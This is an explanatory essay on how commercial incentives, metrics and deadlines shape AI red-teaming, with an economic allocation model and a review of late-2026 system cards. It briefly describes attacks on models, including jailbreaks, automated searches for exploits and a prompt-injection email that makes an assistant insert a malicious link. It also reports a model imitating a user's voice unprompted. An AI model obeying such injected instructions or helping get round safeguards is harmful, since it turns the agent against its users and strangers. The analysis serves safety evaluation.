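# Commercial incentives and where AI companies direct their red-teaming

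## Red-teaming and the economics of choosing what to test

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy against a "blue team". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) recounts how computer security adopted the term for hired hackers who try to break into a client's network. AI developers then borrowed it from computer security. They use it more loosely, usually to mean that people or other AI models try repeatedly to make a model, or a product built on one, do something its developer has ruled out.

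A product's safeguards are the layers meant to stop harmful use: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that block requests or answers, account checks, and monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a defined kind of flaw.

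No company can try every attack on every product in every language. Someone has to decide how to divide the testing time, and that person works for a firm that would lose a lot of money from some failures and very little from others. Economists studied this kind of problem in computer security and employment contracts long before chatbots, and even a little of their mathematics is very useful here.

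### Red-teaming and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It is well suited to comparison because anyone can run the same set on two models and compare their attack success rates. That rate is the share of attempts in which an attack works or, in some reports, the share of scenarios in which it works within a set number of attempts. The two measures can give very different figures for the same attack. An attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

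A red-teamer starts from a threat model, a stated account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which route they would take, and then changes approach as the target responds. In a survey of testing tools, CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files, because lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. If the team tries only burglary and fails, the bank still doesn't know whether an employee could be persuaded to open the vault.

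Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's red team chooses what to test by starting with the damage a product could do, then working out how an adversary might cause it. The team skips attacks that the model is too weak to make dangerous, such as sending a small model encoded messages it cannot read. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that this work is not benchmarking, because a benchmark can only measure a harm that somebody has already defined.

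In practice, red-teaming and fixed tests inform each other. OpenAI turned prompts from human red-teaming into a standing jailbreak test for its models o3 and o4-mini. This is a sensible way to catch old failures that return, though a good score only shows resistance to attacks the company already knows. Fixed tests also become less informative over time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary on a system card from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes models that repeatedly reach the top of the scale on formal tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic therefore adds red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance at a dangerous task.

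### Why a clean result proves little

Red-teaming can show that a weakness exists but cannot show that none does, partly because even a very large testing effort can miss most of the bugs. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who needs only one bug and has 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but because different testers find different bugs, the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson prints 10%, apparently a slip, but the argument holds with either figure.)

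The instructions given to red-teamers also affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They rewrote five real instruction sheets for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, gave each of the 45 versions to the same attacking model, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very exactly than when they fell in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of the harm, and less often when they defined it explicitly. The same models therefore looked more or less safe depending on the instructions, and the team concludes that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". The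 attackers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for human testers.

A report of no failures means that particular people, with particular instructions and limited time, found none. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

### The surfaces a company could test

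A threat surface is any route by which harm can reach or come out of a system, such as a product, an interface, a language or a group of users. A large AI developer has at least these:

- The consumer app. Somebody asks a chatbot a legal question, gets a false answer and relies on it in court. CSET gives this as an example of a threat model, and it contains no attacker at all.
- The API, the interface through which other companies build products on a model, often without the instructions the developer adds in its own app. Microsoft's testers reached a model this way, connected it to speech software and ended up with a proof of concept for automated scam calls.
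- Agents that write code, browse the web or handle email. These face prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a scammer's email causes an assistant to put a malicious link into its summary of the inbox.
- Languages. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety training in English alone carried over surprisingly well. Whether it carries over to low-resource languages, those with little text available for training and few paid testers, the team left open.
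- Groups of users. The same team has played people in grief and people who speak of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot answers them.
- Older and cheaper models. In NBC News tests from October 2025, which the AI Incident Database records, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused harmful requests in all 20 trials, while the older o4-mini gave way 93% of the time and the cheaper GPT-5-mini 49%. ChatGPT moved free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours.

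A company can also deliberately route some of a newer model's requests to an older one. In June 2026, Anthropic described classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that send flagged cybersecurity requests to the earlier Opus 4.8, so any weakness in Opus 4.8 is still a weakness in the product.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of AI red-teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface". Published work falls well short of that. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on how models behave and neglecting the applications and social settings around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 papers on AI red teams and found none that reported scanning a system or exploiting the ordinary software around the model.

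### Who pays for a missed failure

In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that his 2001 paper, often treated as the start of the field, opened with cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent more effectively. Anderson concludes that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

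For an AI company, the problem is external harm, which falls on people other than the company and its paying customers. Someone who answers an automated scam call, for example, has no contract with the model's developer and may never learn who that is. Conventional security testing had less need to consider such people. Sinha and colleagues note that it was mainly concerned with economic and reputational damage to organisations, whereas AI systems also raise other risks, including harm to mental health and attacks on other people's systems.

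### An allocation model

Suppose surface i would cause expected harm Lᵢ if nobody tested it, and the company bears a share sᵢ of that harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost business. Each hour of testing has the same small chance k of uncovering each remaining failure, and engineers fix whatever the testers find. After hᵢ hours, a fraction exp(−k hᵢ) of the harm remains. With k = 0.02, an hour removes about 2% of the remaining harm and 35 hours remove half.

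A company that minimises its own losses will move hours around until the next hour is worth the same to it on every surface it tests. In symbols, it equalises

k sᵢ Lᵢ exp(−k hᵢ).

Somebody who counted everyone's losses would leave out sᵢ and equalise k Lᵢ exp(−k hᵢ). With two surfaces, the company's rule fixes the gap in hours:

h₁ − h₂ = (1/k) ln(s₁L₁ / s₂L₂).

An invented company has 100 hours to divide between red-teaming its office assistant and its API. When the assistant fails, paying customers lose confidential files, and the company bears 80% of the harm. It bears only 20% when the API fails, because criminals use it to defraud strangers. Each surface has L = $10 million and k = 0.02. The assistant therefore gets ln 4 / 0.02, or about 69, more hours than the API, which works out to about 85 hours for the assistant and 15 for the API. That leaves $1.8 million of harm from the assistant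 and $7.4 million from the API.

| Hours (assistant / API) | Harm left, separate attackers | Part the company bears | Harm left, one pool of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 15 | $9.2 million | $2.9 million | $7.4 million |
| 50 / 50 | $7.4 million | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |

By favouring the assistant, the company saves itself about $0.7 million and costs everybody else about $2.6 million. At the 85/15 split, one more hour on the API would prevent roughly $147,000 of harm, and one more on the assistant roughly $37,000. Either hour is worth about $29,000 to the company, so by its own accounts nobody is negligent. If the shares were 0.9 and 0.1, the company would, by the same reasoning, spend all 100 hours on the assistant.

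### When attackers choose the surface

The table's last column rests on an idea from the economist Hal Varian. His 2004 chapter *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways in which effort turns into protection and illustrates them with city walls. Under the total-effort rule, a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. Under the weakest-link rule, protection depends on the wall's lowest point, because the enemy will climb over there. Under the best-shot rule, there are several walls and only the highest matters. Varian modeled several people who each choose how hard to work on a shared system. He showed that under the weakest-link rule, reliability sinks to the level chosen by whoever has the least to gain relative to the cost. The model also fits a single company with many surfaces, provided that attackers can move between them.

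Suppose attackers can switch surfaces. A single pool of attackers, able to do $10 million of harm on an untested surface, goes to whichever surface is weaker. After the 85/15 split, they all use the API and do $7.4 million of harm, so testing the assistant beyond the fifteenth hour prevents no further harm. After an even split, they do $3.7 million. Sinha and colleagues think real attackers behave much like this, taking the easiest path whether it runs through the AI or the software around it.

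Here, though, self-interest would move a company with foresight most of the way to the right split. It bears $1.5 million at 85/15, but would bear about $0.7 million if it tested the two surfaces almost equally. It would not test them exactly equally, because it does best by keeping the API very slightly weaker, so that attackers go where other people bear most of the cost.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a game in which the defender moves first, by committing to a level of testing and repair, and the attacker responds by deciding how hard to search (a Stackelberg game). The attacker gives up once the defender's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with the cost of searching for one. Microsoft's team describes the practical aim similarly,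 as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

But a defender who could deter attackers may decide not to. Majumdar and Chavan find that if repair speed is fixed and existing testing is too weak to deter anyone, full deterrence is worth buying only when one more unit of discovery costs no more than L c / (2 v r). L is the defender's loss per unit of time that a successful attack lasts, c is the attacker's cost per unit of search, v is the attacker's gain per unit of time, and r is how productive the search is. Because L covers only the defender's own loss, a company that bears a fifth of the harm will pay at most a fifth of the price society would pay for deterrence.

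### What breaks the allocation model

The model assumes that the company knows L, but it usually does not. Anderson and Moore, in a survey of security economics, list the measurement of risk as a research challenge, and CSET points out that the harm AI outputs cause is hard to quantify. Because sᵢ and Lᵢ enter the company's rule only as a product, a firm that bears equal shares of both harms but believes the API's harm to be a quarter of the assistant's will choose the same 85/15 split. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the hours alone whether the company is indifferent to strangers or has honestly misjudged the size of the danger. Only the people who made the choice can explain it, and even they may not be able to do so fully.

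It also assumes that an hour of testing one surface does nothing for the others, though it often helps them. For example, a fix for a universal jailbreak found in the app may protect the API as well. Majumdar and Chavan show that if testers draw at random from 100 attacks and each repair blocks only the attack drawn, they need about 519 rounds on average to clear them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 29.

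If each hour the invented company spends on one surface also counts as half an hour on the other, the company spends all 100 hours on the assistant, a more lopsided choice than before. Yet total harm falls to $5.0 million, only $0.5 million more than under an even split, so the distortion adds much less harm than before. How far findings carry over is probably the most important unknown in the calculation, and it must differ from surface to surface. A repaired classifier may serve several products at once, while a better answer to a grieving teenager does nothing for code security.

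Majumdar and Chavan obtain the same exponential decline for a fixed, finite set of N attacks. If each unresolved attack has at least a chance ε of being discovered in every round, the probability that any of them survives t rounds is at most N exp(−εt). The proof requires that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them, although further training can undo them. It also requires that the set of attacks not grow. If new features keep adding attacks, testing can eventually find each particular attack and still leave some other attack open at every moment.

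Reputation gives the company a better incentive. A newspaper that tests a neglected model and publishes the failures raises the share of the harm that the company bears. If bad publicity raised the API's share from 0.2 to 0.5, the company would split its hours about 62 to 38 and leave $7.6 million of harm, close to the $7.4 million left by the even split. The law can also raise the company's share, but the right rule depends on how individual efforts combine to prevent failure. Varian shows that when total effort counts, it is enough to fine whoever can prevent failure most cheaply for the others' losses. When the weakest link decides the outcome, courts need a negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and makes those who fall below it pay.

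### Effort follows what people can measure

Even a company that paid for all the harm it caused would have to get its own staff to look in the right places. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when an employer can measure only some of them. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expect the teacher to work harder on the basic skills that the test covers and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has a single stock of attention, so giving more to one task makes it harder to give any to the others. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may contain no performance pay.

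In red-teaming, attack success rate on a fixed benchmark plays the role of a test score. It is easy to compute, it goes into the system card, and a manager can ask the team to lower it next quarter. No such measure exists for a harm that nobody has defined yet. A team judged on the score will tend to behave as if L were zero on every surface the benchmark leaves out, regardless of the company's true losses there.

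Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and keeping strong incentives for the first. Microsoft divides its safety testing in a similar way, whatever its reasons. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, partner teams run the safety benchmarks, which leaves the red team free to look for harms the benchmarks don't cover.

Hiring outsiders does not remove the problem if the company chooses and pays them. Anderson saw this happen with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. The US government, which relied on the products, had evaluated them itself under an earlier scheme. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, so it had a strong incentive to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions.

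## How red teams choose what to test

Microsoft and OpenAI have published accounts of how they decide what to attack. In these accounts, people list the harms that worry them, judge which are plausible, and test those with the time and staff they have. Neither company describes assigning a dollar value to each surface and dividing testing hours accordingly, as the invented company did. Interviews with red-teamers suggest that the plan often changes once a launch is close.

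### How Microsoft scopes an operation

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

1. The team lists the harms a product could cause once people are using it.
2. It asks what the model can do, since greater ability opens up more routes. In the Phi-3 family, for instance, larger models followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.
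3. It asks where the product will run. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a mistake in the records matters far more.
4. It picks someone to imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions.
5. It works backwards from the harm to the routes that could lead there, and favours simple techniques because real attackers do too.
6. It reports its findings to the product team, which has the job of fixing them.

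Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker seeks it out, though most safety researchers assume an attacker. To check an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts about people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

None of these steps involves estimating how much of the damage Microsoft would have to pay for. If the team works this way, it ranks dangers by total harm rather than by the company's share, as an outsider would want. But the account doesn't explain how a product gets into the queue or how long the team spends on it, and commercial priorities could easily influence both. The account also stops in October 2024. By then the team had already moved from mostly application security in 2021 to harmful content,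 copilots and agents, so its priorities have probably shifted again.

### How OpenAI picks areas and experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes campaigns that bring in outside specialists. OpenAI's staff usually choose the areas to test initially, because they see the model and its early test results before anyone else. They consider abilities that seem to have grown, subjects that have caused policy trouble before, and the uses they expect. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

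OpenAI then recruits people suited to the areas it has chosen to test. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. It also considers testers' professions, ages, locations and languages. Next, it decides which version of the model testers will see, writes their instructions and sets up an interface. Afterwards, staff check whether the findings break an existing policy, and someone has to decide whether to write a new policy for any finding that isn't covered. Staff also turn some of the findings into automated tests.

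Outside testers can add to the list of risks to test. People testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues also value outsiders for reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. That is only partly convincing, since OpenAI still chooses the testers, the areas they start with and the version of the model they test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but later changes may make the results obsolete. Testing the released product gives the most faithful results, but only after the public has access to it.

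OpenAI's priorities have changed since that paper. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the most serious dangers. A company can keep testing for a risk it has downgraded, but its testers then have less leverage to delay a launch.

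Meanwhile, OpenAI has given more attention to what a model might do before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the work into three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Once the public has access, the company guards against both misuse and misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI had already considered the model as a possible source of harm in the GPT-4 campaign, but it now does so at every stage.

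### What happens to the plan inside an organisation

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. All worked in China, for technology companies, testing contractors, universities or government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The study therefore can't show how common any problem is at Microsoft or OpenAI, but it shows in some detail how a testing plan can go wrong.

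Much of the trouble arises because red-teaming starts late. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the blue team, the defenders, ought to win because this would avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting product and produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the fakes might work as social media promotion. When they realized that the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders couldn't fix it, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

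Both of those examples come from outsourced testers, which suggests that outsourcing isn't a complete remedy for in-house bias. Employees have a different problem because, according to one participant, red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs where the developers expect them to look. Contractors may bring fresh ideas, but they negotiate the scope with the client, much as the laboratories Anderson criticised had to please the vendors who paid them. Staffing can also put red teams at a disadvantage. One government project set six junior red-teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

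Some testers had almost no choice about what to test. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided a similar list among themselves and discussed nothing outside it. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her company put shareholders first and, on AI safety compliance, would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out. This is the study's most direct evidence that commercial priorities limit testing, though it comes from only one engineer.

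Few of the red-teamers used research on users. A company building an AI therapy product did consult psychologists, whose questionnaires worked well enough in a clinic but confused or annoyed people when a chatbot delivered them. Another tester's team surveyed older people and found that one false AI-generated warning could destroy their trust in the technology. Ren and colleagues argue that subtle harms like these tend to go unnoticed until after release because testers have little contact with the people who would be harmed.

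### Launch deadlines

The best-known evidence about deadlines at a leading developer is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but days, sometimes less than a week, for newer models. One current tester called this "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* repeat the Financial Times story, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence. Windows Central connects the story with the 2024 departure of Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who said he had disagreed with the leadership over safety strategy. His statement supports the general complaint about priorities but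 does not show how many days testers had.

When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. A better defence is that the number of days is a poor measure of testing. Microsoft's team says automation let it find important flaws faster and test more broadly, and a program can try more attacks in a weekend than a person could in months. But automation helps least with the work that needs people. A biologist still has to read the answers, and a long conversation with someone in distress can't be sped up.

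The allocation model also shows that a short schedule can eliminate testing on the surface the company cares about least, even when the deadline looks neutral. The invented company split 100 hours about 85 to 15 between its office assistant and its API, and that gap of 69 hours stays the same when the budget shrinks. If the launch moves forward and only 69 hours remain, the office assistant gets all of them. Each surface loses about 15 hours, which is all the testing the API had.

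By 2026, OpenAI was describing safety work as something that could slow it down. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of development. This followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra, a coming OpenAI model, might reach OpenAI's top rating for cyber capability. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. It called full safety cases, which are complete evidence-based arguments about risk, an aspiration for now.

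The November document adds practical controls. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls constrain a company in a hurry, but they mainly protect the training process. A rule about when training may continue doesn't guarantee testers a minimum number of days before a product launch.

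### The same gaps without a product to sell

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that commercial incentives fully explain what red teams choose to test. The researchers interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They identified 107 candidates through public datasets and papers and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, citations, and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fifteen of those who accepted were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed.

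This makes the study a poor guide to company priorities but a useful comparison. Most of these people had no launch date or shareholders, yet they neglected many of the same things. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search for prompts that work within a vast space of possible ones. Nineteen tested single prompts rather than conversations. None had worked on red-teaming with anyone outside computer science, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues often found that the question of "risk for whom" had never come up.

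Convenience and academic custom explain much of what red teams choose to test. People who reused an existing dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too, sometimes so they could compare their results fairly with earlier papers. One participant focused on illegal activity because it seemed "most important and most straightforward". Another, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

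Choices about what a dataset covers can affect what companies test. Industry produced 53 of the 107 datasets and code repositories, 19 alone and 34 with universities. A company that adopts a ready-made dataset also adopts its gaps, even if nobody there wants to neglect anyone.

### How much the wording matters

After a team chooses an area, someone has to tell the testers what to look for. In the instruction experiment by Feffer and colleagues, "broad" instructions named only a kind of harm, "middling" ones named a subtype, and "exact" ones added a specific example of that subtype. Broad and exact instructions did better overall than middling ones, but the detailed results were less clear-cut.

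| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middling | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

*Attack success rate across five target models*

Only psychological harm shows the dip in the middle. For the other two, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more exact. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either narrower kind. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger triggers a well-guarded model's refusals, while a vague request may not. A team that asks only about the most alarming dangers could therefore overestimate the model's safety.

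Other features made a larger difference. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions had the lowest rate, at 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones.

These figures need more caution than the table does. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and how exactly the instructions named it, but the examples and definitions came with the five original instruction sheets. Organisations including Anthropic and Meta had written those sheets for human testers, and the sheets differed in many other ways. A single AI judge also scored all the answers. Still, the main patterns held when the team repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

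In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. That comparison is based on three kinds of harm and five models, and it is less surprising than it sounds, because looking for a different harm is a different test. The instructions' exactness, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation. Wording still matters enough that a company should publish or at least describe its instructions alongside its success rates, though better wording can't make up for leaving a surface untested.

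### Models, whole systems and missing attackers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the broader criticism that companies test models they have already built when they should question the whole system from the start. It proposes red-teaming at seven stages: idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. The late testing that Ren and colleagues describe fits this criticism.

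The criticism that companies ignore whole systems is too sweeping. Microsoft's team attacks complete products as well as models, and warns that a weakness found in a model alone may not exist in the product around it. In one AI video service, the serious flaw was an outdated video-processing component, which questioning the model would not have revealed. The criticism about timing is harder to dismiss, because all five of the cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues present start from something that already exists.

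Critics also say that AI red-teaming lacks real threat models. Microsoft's test of automated scam calls has a nearly complete one. The attacker is a scammer who wants money or personal details, has access to a model and readily available speech software, and reaches the victim through conversation. Some of Microsoft's other cases describe the attacker only as an "adversarial user", which could be almost anyone.

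OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model meets the company's published threshold for critical cyber capability if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold doesn't specify who would use this dangerous ability or against whom. OpenAI (2026) introduced a second framework in May to match Californian and European rules, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Two testers at the company could therefore reasonably start from different definitions.

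So the criticism no longer holds for everything the large companies do. It applies much better to the keyword lists in China and to datasets built to collect as many successful prompts as possible, which include little or nothing about the attacker. Red teams often leave the victim undefined too. When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, one said teenagers, another said gullible people, and a third said only the customers of the company's own shopping platform.

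## What system cards from late 2026 say about where testing went

System cards are the closest thing to a public record of how AI companies spend their testing time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which blocks fewer of them. Both companies have since announced newer models, Anthropic in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9 and OpenAI in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

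Many of the tests in these cards measure what a model can do without safeguards. The British government's AI Security Institute also ran tests of this kind. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and says the results don't reflect the public product. Such tests show how much damage a successful jailbreak could do, but red-teaming is needed to find out how hard the jailbreak is.

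### A ledger of who tested what

In the Astra card, OpenAI names several outside testers, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks; Irregular, a security lab that measures models' hacking skills; and Gray Swan, which makes tools that attack models automatically. OpenAI also used four private red-teaming firms that it doesn't name. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself, with some help from outside evaluators. It also finds crowd workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but its paragraph about them doesn't give their number or hours.

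SecureBio gives the dates of its work in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of biology trials with expert participants.

| Surface | Model | Who tested | Reported amount or unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biology safeguards | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attackers | About 200,000 GPU-hours, for one part of the work |
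| Jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | Private red-teaming firms | Four firms |
| Biology, with and without safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |
| Biology capability | Mythos 5.2 | Expert participants | 16 people per scenario, 16-hour limit |
| Cyber capability | GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | 258 challenges |
| Cyber capability | GPT-6 Astra | The model working alone, with OpenAI staff supervising | 41 hours on a browser, up to 12 on an operating system |
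| Prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 1,810 attacks |
| Coding agents | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, simulating its own staff's use | More than 54,000 tasks |
| Everyday harmful requests | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, with tests based on real conversations | Percentage of safe replies |
| Self-harm and emotional reliance | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated users | Percentage of safe replies |
| Influence operations | Mythos 5.1 | Simulated targets | A score on a risk scale |
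| Adversarial testing in general | Fable 5.1 | Crowd workers | None |

The entries in the last column can't be added up because they mix chips, firms, calendar days and tasks, but they show a rough pattern. The companies quantify much of their cyber, biology and agent testing, while for everyday harms they mostly report how well the model did, which is little evidence of how hard anyone tried to make it fail.

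### Why cyber and biology get so much adversarial testing

OpenAI attacked Astra's cyber and biology safeguards with old jailbreaks and then with systematic variations of them. Neither approach produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on its benchmark. OpenAI also ran automated searches for new techniques, which found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It says it has since put mitigations in place. Much of this work used access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real attackers don't have. That makes it a demanding test, and OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the attacks that succeeded.

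The four private firms had less access. OpenAI gave them a testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary customer. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI has worked with private red-teamers over several launches and argues that familiarity with its policies improves their attacks. That is probably true, but the firms also depend on OpenAI as a client.

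This concentration looks odd under the allocation model, because most of the harm from a major cyberattack or an engineered disease would fall on strangers. Government action is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US soon imposed export controls on it because of a jailbreak technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When a model's danger to strangers leads to export controls, the company loses sales and so bears a larger share of the loss.

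OpenAI's rules have a similar effect. Its leadership had to judge the cyber and biology safeguards sufficient before Astra could launch, so a serious failure there could delay revenue even if no criminal ever exploited it. A simpler explanation is still possible, that people at both companies consider these the worst dangers. The list of dangers is also growing. The Astra card has threat models for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, and the GPT-6.2 card adds one for AI self-improvement, according to the contents listed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

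### The fixed jailbreak tests

OpenAI also has a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biology, violence and cyber. AI attackers that were instructed to beat earlier GPT models wrote the prompts. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI later ran the same test on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it released on September 22.

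| Harm | GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

*Share of attacks that each model refused, without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products*

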